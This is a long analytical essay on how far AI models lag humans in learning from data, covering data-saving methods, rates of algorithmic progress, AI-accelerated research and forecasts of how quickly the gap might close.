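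Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and rates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly the compute needed for a given performance falls. A developer who gets the same performance from half as many parameters halves the compute but uses just as much text. Some progress increases the need for text, as when developers adopted Chinchilla scaling and saved compute by training smaller models on more tokens.

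Training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while children hear no more words than they used to. The gap in token count therefore widens by a factor of ten every two and a half years. Models also perform much better than they did, so the widening gap doesn't mean that they have become worse learners. Text was easy to get, and developers used more of it to get better models.

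### Whether anyone has measured a rate

No one seems to have published an estimate of how much less text AI models need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. The closest measurements are of other kinds of learning.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) used published training curves to measure how much practice each algorithm needed to reach a given score. On Atari games, data efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months, a 1.6- to 2.3-fold gain per year. On simulated control tasks, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the algorithm received exact measurements and every 4 to 9 months when it received only pixels. These are true rates of data-efficiency progress, but they describe systems that learn one task from scratch, and they only cover progress up to 2021.

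*EdgeBench* (2026) reports a faster and more recent trend. It measures how much AI agents improve their scores during two hours of work on 18 tasks. This improvement grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the fitted trend doubles about every three months. Newer models also turned a larger share of their attempts into new best scores, so their gains didn't come only from trying more often. But an agent that improves twice as much in two hours doesn't necessarily need half as much experience to reach a given score. The agent also starts with what it learned from trillions of tokens in training.

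The BabyLM Challenge holds the amount of text fixed and compares scores. Getting a rate of improvement in data efficiency from it would require estimating how much text the older methods would have needed to reach the newer scores. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a 2026 entry for which an AI system did the literature search, method development and experiments. AI may therefore speed up this kind of research too, though a single entry can't show a trend.

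Entrants in another competition, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), train on 100 million tokens of web text and aim for the lowest loss, with almost no limit on compute in the main track. The first record dates from 26 February 2026. By 19 March, Q Labs reported that the best entry matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving in data. By June, the saving had reached 12.9-fold. Extrapolating from the first three weeks would give an implausibly high rate of progress, and the later entries also used far more compute than the early ones.

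For language models, the best substitute is probably the 1.24-fold yearly gain that Patel and his co-author found from newer training recipes on the same text. However, that gain is in compute, and their experiment didn't test how little text a model needs.

### What larger models can save

Brain size is a popular explanation for the data gap. Larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss, and the brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that leading models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 to 30 times larger.

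The Chinchilla scaling law gives an estimate of how much that could help. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it in 2022 to training runs of many sizes:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data. A, B, α and β are constants that set how quickly the other two terms shrink.

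Suppose a developer has chosen N and D to get the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Compute depends on N × D, so making the model 1% larger means using about 1% less text. At the best choice, this small trade leaves the loss unchanged, which requires that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term A/N^α is therefore β/α times as large as the data term B/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no size term. The developer could then use less text until the data term had grown by a factor of 1 + β/α, and the loss would be back where it started. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the amount of text falls by a factor of

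(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, which gives a factor of about 8.5. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, and their values of about 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β give a factor of about 7. Neither factor depends on A, B, E or the size of the training run.

The table shows what finite increases in size would save, using the original constants.

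| Model size, compared with the compute-optimal size | Text needed falls by | Training compute rises by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 10 times | 3.7-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 30 times | 4.9-fold | 6.1-fold |
| 100 times | 6.0-fold | 17-fold |
| 1,000 times | 7.3-fold | 140-fold |
| Infinite | 8.5-fold | Infinite |

A model 20 to 30 times larger would need 4.5 to 4.9 times less text, far less than the 100,000-fold gap. One synapse could be worth many parameters, since researchers have needed networks of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron. But if the formula holds, this hardly matters, because even an infinitely large model would reduce the text needed by less than a factor of ten. Patel makes the same argument and concludes that humans must be "on a different scaling curve altogether."

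However, the limit applies only to a model that starts at the compute-optimal size. Developers often train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model is ten times smaller than the optimal size for its text, the same formula allows a 40-fold saving in data from unlimited growth. Part of the data gap therefore comes from a commercial choice. Self-driving cars are an extreme case. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is about 3,000 times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. This small size may partly explain why these systems train on so many miles of driving.

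Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the formula to models trained only once on each text, with ordinary settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied training with scarce text and unlimited compute. With 200 million tokens and the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because it memorised its training text. They then raised weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorisation, to up to 30 times the usual strength. With this change, each increase in model size they tested improved performance, and the excess loss was almost inversely proportional to model size.

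Better settings can therefore change the curve, which weakens Patel's conclusion. But even with better settings, increasing size is not enough on its own. Extrapolated to infinite size, the improved recipe was only 2.29 times as data-efficient as the best standard one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that a shortage of text hurts large models more than small ones. The Chinchilla formula misses this effect because it has separate terms for size and data, so it may overstate how much data a larger model can save when text is very scarce.

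*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* gives brain size a much bigger role. It proposes training models with perhaps 100 trillion parameters on a small, carefully filtered collection of text, with a learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) that repeatedly swings from very high to low. The high rates would keep the model from settling into memorisation, and its size would leave it room to find more general rules. This could explain why people remember so little of what they read but generalise well from it. The essay calls the proposal speculative. It also notes that children can lose half their brain early in life and still develop surprisingly well, which is hard to square with any explanation based on size.

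### Getting more from the same text

Repeating training text is the way to save data that requires the least extra compute. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training once on four times as much text. The model processes the same number of tokens either way, so this fourfold saving in data requires almost no extra compute. Further repeats help less and less.

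Kim and colleagues also trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model makes somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them out. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters were 3.75 times as data-efficient as the best standard recipe, which already used repetition. Extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models raised the saving to 5.17-fold. They also trained a single small model on text generated by a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the group's improvement in loss, so most of the extra compute needed to run a group can be avoided.

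Kim and colleagues got a larger reduction in data when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Eight models that used 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average across three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model that used 73 billion. They call this a 17.5-fold reduction. But the comparison model used the original training settings, and about half of the improvement over those settings at 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches and repeating the data rather than averaging the models.

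In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind the 12.9-fold saving in the Slowrun. They trained five models of 1.8 billion parameters from different random starting points. The learning rate rose and fell in cycles, and they saved a copy of each model every two passes through the text. After a warm-up, each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before it. The final system combined the predictions of the copies that complemented each other best. Altogether, the models made 960 passes over 100 million tokens.

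Training took about 10^21 FLOP (6 × 1.8 billion parameters × 96 billion processed tokens). This leaves out the extra compute from a group of layers that the model ran five times on each pass. A standard model with 20 tokens per parameter would take only about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train on 1.29 billion tokens. By this estimate, the 12.9-fold saving in text took at least 2,000 times as much compute. Answering a prompt also takes more compute, because each copy in the final combination has to process it.

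Most of the saving took less compute than that. Mandal and colleagues reached a tenfold saving in text after about 56 passes, which by the same estimate takes around 200 times the standard compute. A more conventional group of models needed 256 passes to reach the same saving. So better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given saving in text.

The final models were still weak, answering 49% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science on which guessing gives about 25%. The experiment shows that a weak model can learn from 13 times less text. It is unknown whether a model as capable as a person could do the same.

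Hiding random words in the training text while the model learns to predict what comes next gives a smaller gain in data efficiency. Xu and colleagues estimate that it helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text, even with strong weight decay. It roughly doubles the compute per step, because the model has to process both the original text and the version with gaps.

### Making artificial training data

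Developers can also generate extra training data. In 2026, Dan Lee and colleagues trained models on patterns from cellular automata, grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. To predict the next cell, a model has to infer the rule from the earlier steps. Training first on about 160 million tokens of these patterns made later training on ordinary text converge 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. The patterns worked better than a preliminary stage with ten times as many tokens of web text. This seemed to save both data and compute.

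The result has not held up well. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reproduced one of the experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. It then changed only the scale of the random numbers that represent words at the start of training. The model that had not been trained on cellular automata improved by 9%, and the advantage of training on them disappeared.

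They also found that, at equal compute and with only 100 million tokens of real text, repeating that text lowered the loss more than using part of the compute to train on artificial patterns. When they gave the artificial patterns extra compute instead, training on them helped at 50 and 100 million tokens of real text but not at a billion. Stern and colleagues suspect that the models forget what they learned from the patterns once ordinary training begins. Their largest model had 881 million parameters, so a benefit at much larger scale is possible, but they found no sign of one.

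Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, stays closer to real text. It finds pairs of related documents and trains a model to write one given the other. That model then writes new documents to add to the training data. Ordinary training treats each document separately, so it misses much of what related documents have in common.

The researchers tested models with 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. The new documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that a model got from 20 times as much unique text. If performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of text, 60% of the improvement corresponds to 20^0.6, or about six times as much text, rather than 12 times. The developer also has to pay for searching the collection, training the writing model and generating the documents.

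### Practising in a learned simulation

A system that learns by acting can get by with less real experience if it practises inside a model of its environment. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training. It first learned to predict how the game would look after each action, then practised in its own predictions. Some earlier systems used about 100 times as much data and did worse.

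The system kept most of its ability to predict the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included a record of which keys the player pressed and the rest were plain video. But the method needs compute to train a large video model and then generate the practice, and 2,500 hours is still more than a year of full-time play.

EfficientZero V2 also learns a model of each game and searches through possible futures before it moves. It re-evaluates old moves with its latest model so it can learn from them again. Its median score after two hours of practice per Atari game was 1.29 times the human reference level. But people beat every deep-learning system in the comparison on nine games: *Alien*, *Amidar*, *BattleZone*, *Freeway*, *Frostbite*, *Hero*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Private Eye* and *Seaquest*. Most of these require exploring a maze or working for a long time before any reward. EfficientZero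 V2 does best at fast games with frequent rewards, such as *Demon Attack*, where it scores about 23,000 against a person's 2,000. More computation per move doesn't seem to replace what people already know about where to look.

Byrnes objects to leaving simulated practice out of comparisons with people. A person who replays a memory mostly stops paying attention to the world, so the replay takes time away from new experience. His example is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that trained on 40 million games against itself. He would still consider those games important even if AlphaZero had needed only 100 games with an outside simulator to learn the rules. The same objection applies to the 960 passes in the Slowrun, since nobody goes back 960 times over everything they have ever heard or read. These methods help a developer who has run out of text, but they are weaker evidence that AI has started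 to learn as people do.

### Paying for data with compute

Except for the first few repetitions, nearly all of these savings require extra compute. This supports the argument, published in June 2026, that closing most of the remaining data gap will take more compute. Cellular automata were its example of a method that saves both data and compute, but the later experiments have largely ruled out this exception.

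The brain also seems to use a lot of computation per word. Dividing 10^24 FLOP by 133 million tokens of language gives about 7.5 × 10^15 FLOP per token. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 40 trillion tokens uses 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per token, or 3,000 times less. The comparison is rough because much of the brain's computation goes into seeing and moving. But it suggests training a model on about 130 million tokens with 10^24 FLOP, an experiment a large developer could easily afford. The largest Slowrun result used about a thousandth of that much computation.

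Progress comes from better methods as well as more compute. The Slowrun also has a track limited to one hour on eight chips, where entrants reduced the loss from 3.402 to 3.195 between late February and late April 2026, according to Q Labs. Under the relationship between loss and text that Kim and colleagues fitted, that reduction is equivalent to training on nearly twice as much text. The entries' running time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes, so most of the gain came from better methods.

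Patel thinks that leading developers have made little progress of this kind. As evidence, he notes that open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't learn the training tricks from those answers. If the tricks mattered most, catching up should take longer. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since competitors can also learn the tricks from published research, hire people who know them, or find them independently.

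Even if Patel is right about the past, developers had little reason to use text efficiently while it was plentiful. That is changing. Web text grows only about 3% a year, according to an estimate cited by Kim and colleagues, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. The Slowrun's quick gains suggest that researchers had neglected some easy ways to improve data efficiency. These gains don't show that enough improvements exist to reach human efficiency, and progress slowed sharply after the first tenfold gain.

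Patel's point that models learn new skills slowly even after pretraining is harder to answer. The 17.5-fold saving in mathematics is encouraging, but it required eight models and 4 billion tokens of further training.

### What the demonstrated savings add up to

The savings from different methods can't all be multiplied together, because many of them overlap. Four passes (4), infinite model size (8.5), averaged models (5.17), the Slowrun method (12.9) and synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (about 6) have a product of more than 13,000, which would close a data gap of 10,000 if the savings were independent. But the Slowrun method already uses repetition, averaging and a model far larger than usual for its amount of text, so its 12.9-fold saving has to replace the first three factors.

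A more careful calculation starts with the 12.9-fold saving and adds only methods that might provide something new. Multiplying by 6 for synthetic documents and 1.3 for hidden words gives a saving of about 100-fold, which would shrink the 10,000-fold gap to 100-fold. These savings may also overlap, because rewriting documents, hiding words and repeating text all help a model get more out of the same material. If the two additions contributed nothing, the gap would still be about 780-fold. A 100,000-fold gap would shrink to between 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold.

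The calculation also assumes that data savings measured on small datasets hold for large ones. Kim and colleagues found similar savings from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, but leading models train on roughly 10,000 times more than that. If the increase in compute also held at that scale, matching Grok 4's performance with 12.9 times less text would take 2,000 times its training compute, or about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 200 times the compute Epoch AI's trend implies for the largest training run at the end of 2026, and most of the data gap would remain.

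## Working out the years and their uncertainty

Nobody has measured a rate for gaps in data, so the full calculation only works for gaps in compute. Each entry in the table is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor.

| Rate of improvement | 10-fold gap | 100-fold | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold a year (core learning algorithm) | 8.8 years | 17.6 | 26.3 | 35.1 | 43.9 |
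| 2.8-fold (2024 baseline) | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| 6-fold (most capable models) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| 60-fold (fastest catch-up estimate) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 14-fold (2.8-fold from algorithms, 5-fold from compute) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

In Greenblatt's scenario, an early brain-like AI needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime. Matching the brain's efficiency would take 6.6 years at the baseline rate, 3.9 years at the rate for the most capable models, and 26 years if progress came only from the core learning algorithm. If other developers could distil the first system, something like the 60-fold rate might apply, which would cut the time to 1.7 years.

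The formula also gives the yearly efficiency improvement that a takeoff of a given length would need. Closing a 1,000-fold gap within Byrnes's two years would take a 32-fold improvement each year. Closing it in six months would take a million-fold a year, far above any overall estimate. Closing it in seven years would take 2.7-fold a year, almost exactly the baseline.

Forethought's 100,000-fold gap takes five-thirds as long to close as Greenblatt's at any given rate of progress. That is 11.1 years at the baseline rate and 6.4 years at sixfold a year. Replacing Forethought's forecast for GPT-6's training run with the trend value for the end of 2026, which is about 20 times lower, reduces the baseline answer to 8.2 years. A 20-fold error in the size of the training run therefore changes the baseline answer by only about three years.

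The last row is about covering a gap rather than closing it, and it counts from today's largest training runs rather than from a human lifetime, so it fits neither case. Greenblatt's system would need less compute than the trend value for the end of 2026. Forethought's would need 20 times the trend value, and developers would cover that gap in 1.1 years, not 4.3, at 14-fold annual growth.

### Which input matters more

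At the baseline rate, raising the gap from 10 to 10,000 raises the answer from 2.2 to 8.9 years, a fourfold spread. With the gap fixed at 1,000, raising the rate from 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year cuts the answer from 26.3 years to 1.7, a spread of almost 16-fold. The answer is the logarithm of the gap divided by the logarithm of the rate, so the two spreads multiply. Varying both gives a range of seven months to 35 years.

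Part of this contrast comes from the very wide range of rates, so it is fairer to change each input by the same factor, such as two. Doubling the gap from 1,000-fold to 2,000-fold adds one halving time, or eight months, to the baseline answer of 6.6 years. If the gap stays at 1,000-fold, doubling the baseline rate cuts the answer to 4.0 years, while halving the rate to 1.4-fold a year triples the answer to 20 years.

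The estimate depends most on the rate of progress when that rate is slow, because the calculation divides by the logarithm of the yearly factor, which approaches zero as the factor approaches 1. For a 1,000-fold gap, assuming progress of 1.3-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold adds almost 12 years, while assuming 16-fold instead of 60-fold adds less than one. The disagreement over how fast the core learning algorithm improves therefore affects the estimate much more than the disagreement over catch-up rates, even though it is smaller.

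A single best guess leaves out most of this uncertainty. If gaps of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are equally likely, and so are rates of 1.3-fold, 2.8-fold and 6-fold a year, the nine possible answers are 2.6, 3.9, 4.4, 5.1, 6.6, 8.9, 17.6, 26.3 and 35.1 years. Their median is 6.6 years and their mean is 12.3, although none falls between 8.9 and 17.6. Averaging the three rates first and then converting a 1,000-fold gap would give 5.7 years, less than half the mean.

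With a more realistic range of rates, the mean number of years can be infinite. The Rosetta Stone estimate ranges from 1 to 50 times a year, and at a factor of 1 there is no progress, so the gap never closes. The median is still usable, as long as it is reported with a range.

The size of the gap and the yearly rate of progress are probably not independent either. Someone whose standard is learning an unfamiliar job will tend to choose a large gap, such as 1,000 to 10,000, and a slow rate, such as 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year, because better data for known tasks doesn't count. Those values give 15 to 35 years. Someone whose standard is doing established expert work will tend to choose a smaller gap, such as 100 to 1,000, and a faster rate, such as 6-fold to 10-fold a year, which gives 2 to 4 years. Because these ranges don't overlap, giving one for each standard is more informative than blending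 them.

### If research effort stops growing

All these answers assume that AI progresses at a constant rate, but it hasn't. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which came from reasoning models.

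Past progress also depended on growing inputs. Labs hired more researchers and gave them more chips for experiments, while the easiest improvements got used up. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes the conventional economic model of this, in which ideas get harder to find but society spends more on finding them. A simple version is

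growth rate of A = c × E / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is research effort (researchers and experiment compute combined), and c is a constant. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A fixed effort produces steady exponential progress if β is zero, but effort has to keep growing to hold the rate steady if β is above zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 0.5. Each time efficiency quadruples, the same research effort then produces progress at half the previous rate. At the baseline rate, efficiency quadruples every 16 months, so research effort has to double every 16 months, or grow 1.7-fold a year, to maintain that rate.

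If effort stayed at today's level instead, progress would start at the baseline rate and then slow. The first tenfold improvement would take 4.2 years, the second 13 and the third 42. A 1,000-fold gap would take 59 years to close, compared with 6.6 at a constant rate. With β at 0.25, it would take 18 years. Nobody knows the right value of β for language models, but if research effort stops growing, any value well above zero makes the constant-rate answer much too short.

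A slowdown is more likely than a complete stop. As in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, halving the logarithmic growth rate of effort would eventually halve the rate of progress, whatever the value of β. The baseline would then fall to about 1.7-fold a year, and closing a 1,000-fold gap would take up to 13 years.

### When AI speeds up the research

AI systems can also supply research effort, and they seem to supply a lot of it at one lab. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. This follows from METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled, with perhaps 80% of the doubling due to AI, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large was under 4% in even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts.

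The underlying measurement compares how fast Anthropic's scores on its own version of a capability index rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the earlier scores of Anthropic's models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If AI accounted for 80% of a 1.4-fold speed-up, its contribution would be only 1.3-fold.

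An overall speed-up also has to be converted into a speed-up in algorithms before it can go into the formula. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If AI doubles the overall rate of progress without any extra chips, algorithms alone would have to account for the increase, by improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

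The rates in the table of years give much the same answer. Fivefold compute growth is 0.70 orders of magnitude a year, and sixfold algorithmic progress is 0.78, for a total of 1.48. If compute growth stays the same, doubling the total requires 2.26 orders of magnitude a year from algorithms, or 2.9 times the old rate. To speed up the total by Lifland and colleagues' factor of 1.7, algorithms would have to improve 2.3 times as fast. Algorithmic progress alone would then close a 1,000-fold gap in 1.7 years instead of 3.9, even if the speed-up never grew.

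That result is fragile because it extrapolates from one company's scores on well-specified tasks to training efficiency in general. But it shows that a seemingly modest speed-up in overall progress could imply a much larger speed-up in algorithmic progress.

Cotra then estimates how much faster the researchers would have to work. They need compute to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone has limited value. In a simple model where labour and experiment compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten, because several months of faster progress have already used up more of the easy ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which is consistent with this estimate, though people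 often overestimate how much time a tool saves them.

Diminishing returns also mean that AI has to keep contributing more to hold the new pace. With β at 0.5, doubling the rate of algorithmic progress requires effort to double every 8 months instead of every 16. If effort from people and chips still doubles only every 16 months, AI's multiplier on their work has to double every 16 months too. A lab whose AI tools stopped improving would slowly fall back towards its old rate of progress.

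### Evidence from OpenAI's code

Public code gives outsiders a less complete view of the same change, but nothing is redacted. In July 2026, Epoch AI examined the work of 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It used three AI models to estimate how long each accepted code change would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI, then added up the estimates for each contributor and day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

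The starting figure of 2% is unreliable because it represents about two days out of 101. The share was 0.7% and 1.0% in the next two quarters, then rose to 5% in early 2026. The later quarters have many more observations, so the rise is fairly convincing. The sizes of the estimates are less reliable, since the highest of the three models' estimates for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest.

Epoch AI treats the figures as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something simpler. On three-quarters of the working days in the latest quarter, the output was worth less than 12 hours of unassisted work. Writing code is also only part of research. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI made only that half ten times as fast, the researcher would work 1.8 times as fast overall. The Codex data are evidence that AI's contribution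 is growing, but they don't provide a rate for the formula.

### How far research can be split up

Once AI can do the research itself, a lab could run a million copies of it. Trammell argues that this would not make progress a million times faster, because only so much research can usefully happen at once. Two teams working at the same time may make the same discovery, which only counts once. He gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

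AI research has similar limits. Many steps in a training run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or better methods. The AI researchers also have to combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work.

Trammell notes that better tools, such as Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents, can raise these limits. If such tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the conventional model still holds. If they improve more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology as a whole, progress still accelerates without limit, though it takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which of these is true. Trammell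 suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs immediately. They could also become more capable, which would help even if their number stayed the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has so far seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. However, Trammell's limit might only appear with many more AI researchers than any lab runs today.

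### An illustrative conversion into calendar time

Suppose that research already runs 1.5 times as fast as its historical rate, and that this factor doubles every year. These numbers are only illustrative. After *t* calendar years, the total progress, measured in years at the old rate, is

1.5 × (2^t − 1) / ln(2)

Closing a 1,000-fold gap takes 6.6 years of progress at the baseline rate. The first calendar year brings 2.2 years of progress and the second brings 4.3, for a total of 6.5, so this would take about two calendar years. It would take 4.4 calendar years if the factor stayed at 1.5, and 2.7 if the factor doubled every two years.

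A yearly doubling has some support. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed an AI speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, a pace that doubles the speed-up in a year. But many other curves fit those two points. For AI's effect on coding speed, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates the speed-up minus 1, so that only the excess over normal speed grows exponentially. By that method, the excess grows from 0.2 to 0.7 between May and November, doubling about every 3.3 months. Starting from a speed-up of 1.5 and continuing at that pace, the 6.6 years of progress would take only 1.3 calendar years, compared with 2.7 if the excess doubled once a year.

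Acceleration makes the choice of historical rate less important. At a historical rate of 1.3-fold a year, a 1,000-fold gap is worth 26.3 years of progress, four times as many as at the baseline rate. But if AI's 1.5-fold speed-up of research doubles every year, those 26.3 years of progress take 3.7 calendar years, less than twice as long as at the baseline rate. This assumes that AI speeds up work on the core learning algorithm as much as it speeds up other research, which nobody has shown.

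The example also requires a large contribution from AI. With β at 0.5, total research effort would have to grow almost 120-fold in the two years. People and chips, growing as before, would supply a factor of 2.8, so AI's multiplier on their work would have to grow about 40-fold. That might be possible, because algorithmic efficiency would rise about 850-fold over the same period. If the compute needed to run AI fell along with the compute needed to train it, the same chips could run hundreds of times as many AI researchers. Whether they would do 40 times as much useful work depends on how far research can be split up among them.

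### Common errors

Most mistakes in published conversions are easy to find by checking for the following.

- Mixed units. The baseline of 0.45 orders of magnitude a year is easy to misread as 45% a year, which turns 6.6 years into 18.6 for a 1,000-fold gap. The gap and the rate should also both be in FLOP, not one in FLOP and the other in dollars.
- A catch-up rate applied to the frontier. The 60-fold rate gives 1.7 years for a 1,000-fold gap, while the sixfold frontier rate gives 3.9. The faster rate needs an existing AI that has already reached the target level.
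- Compute counted twice. The 14-fold rate already includes fivefold growth in training compute. Multiplying by five again gives 70-fold, and a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute then seems to take 1.6 years instead of 2.6.
- A data gap converted at a compute rate. If the gap is a ratio of words or tokens, none of the rows in the table apply to it. It is better to leave such a gap in orders of magnitude than to give a number of years.
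- Years of progress read as a date. Counting 6.6 years from December 2026 gives the middle of 2033, but only if research keeps its historical pace. The same 6.6 years of progress take about two calendar years in the example with a yearly doubling, and 59 if research effort stops growing and β is 0.5.

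## Judging whether the gap would close gradually, suddenly or not at all

Dividing the gap by a rate of progress assumes that the gap shrinks a little every year. It might instead close within months, after somebody finds a much better learning algorithm, or stay open for decades while AI becomes powerful anyway. Greenblatt expects it to close fairly gradually, Byrnes expects it to close suddenly, and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes about AI on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects it to last.

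### The case for ordinary continuation

Greenblatt's argument, in his reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, does not depend on language models being the right kind of algorithm. He expects developers to have a weaker version of any new method before the complete one, and to combine it with language models if that makes it more useful. He also expects it to work first on very large clusters, because extra compute can make up for a poor algorithm. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The rest of the gap would then close through ordinary progress. Greenblatt estimates that two years of AI progress amount to about a 400-fold increase in effective compute. At that pace a 1,000-fold gain takes 2.3 years, though part of it comes from larger training runs, which compensate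 for the efficiency gap without narrowing it.

Byrnes accepts that early versions would work badly, but he thinks they would impress nobody until very late. Language models can already do so much that a new method will get little money or attention until it does something they can't. A partial copy of the brain's algorithm probably wouldn't do that, so it would be treated like probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI that has some enthusiasts and a few benchmark wins but that most of the field ignores. By the time it could do something language models can't, it would be nearly finished. So he estimates only 0 to 30 person-years of work between the first impressive version and superintelligence, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario.

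He thinks most of the work comes before that point because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. This brings them quickly to roughly human level, but then they have nothing better to imitate. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did in Go. Any obstacle that could stop it would probably do so early, and once it understood as much as a person, more training would take it further.

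This makes a short final stretch plausible, but it could also be long. Another commenter on the essay asked what would happen if the brain's algorithm consisted of, say, 20 separate innovations. With a few of them, developers might have an AI that was extremely expensive, or only as able as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years. This could happen even if, as Byrnes believes, intelligence has a fairly simple core. Greenblatt points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet the field took many years to develop it.

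### Whether half a brain would be useful

The commenter with the 20 innovations also cited evolution as evidence that the gap would close gradually. Evolution searches in small steps and keeps the ones that help, so each part of the brain's algorithm should have been useful when it appeared, not only once all 20 were in place. The commenter conceded that one part might still account for most of the benefit.

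Another person replied with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of simpler working machines, but someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until they add the last piece. Researchers who copy the brain also don't follow the order in which its parts evolved.

A step that helped an animal also needn't impress an AI developer. An artificial rat would be a remarkable piece of science, but it couldn't compete with a language model. According to the steam engine reply, rats may also already have all the fundamental insights, and much of later evolution went into supplying a larger brain with oxygen and protecting it from cancer. A developer could skip those steps and buy more chips. Nobody understands the cortex well enough to know whether this is right. If it is, the evolutionary evidence favours a jump, but if people have several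 innovations that rats lack, it favours gradual progress.

The premise that developers would combine a new method with existing models has better support. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* notes that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers became a central part of training for every frontier model in 2025 alone. Developers added it to their language models instead of starting again.

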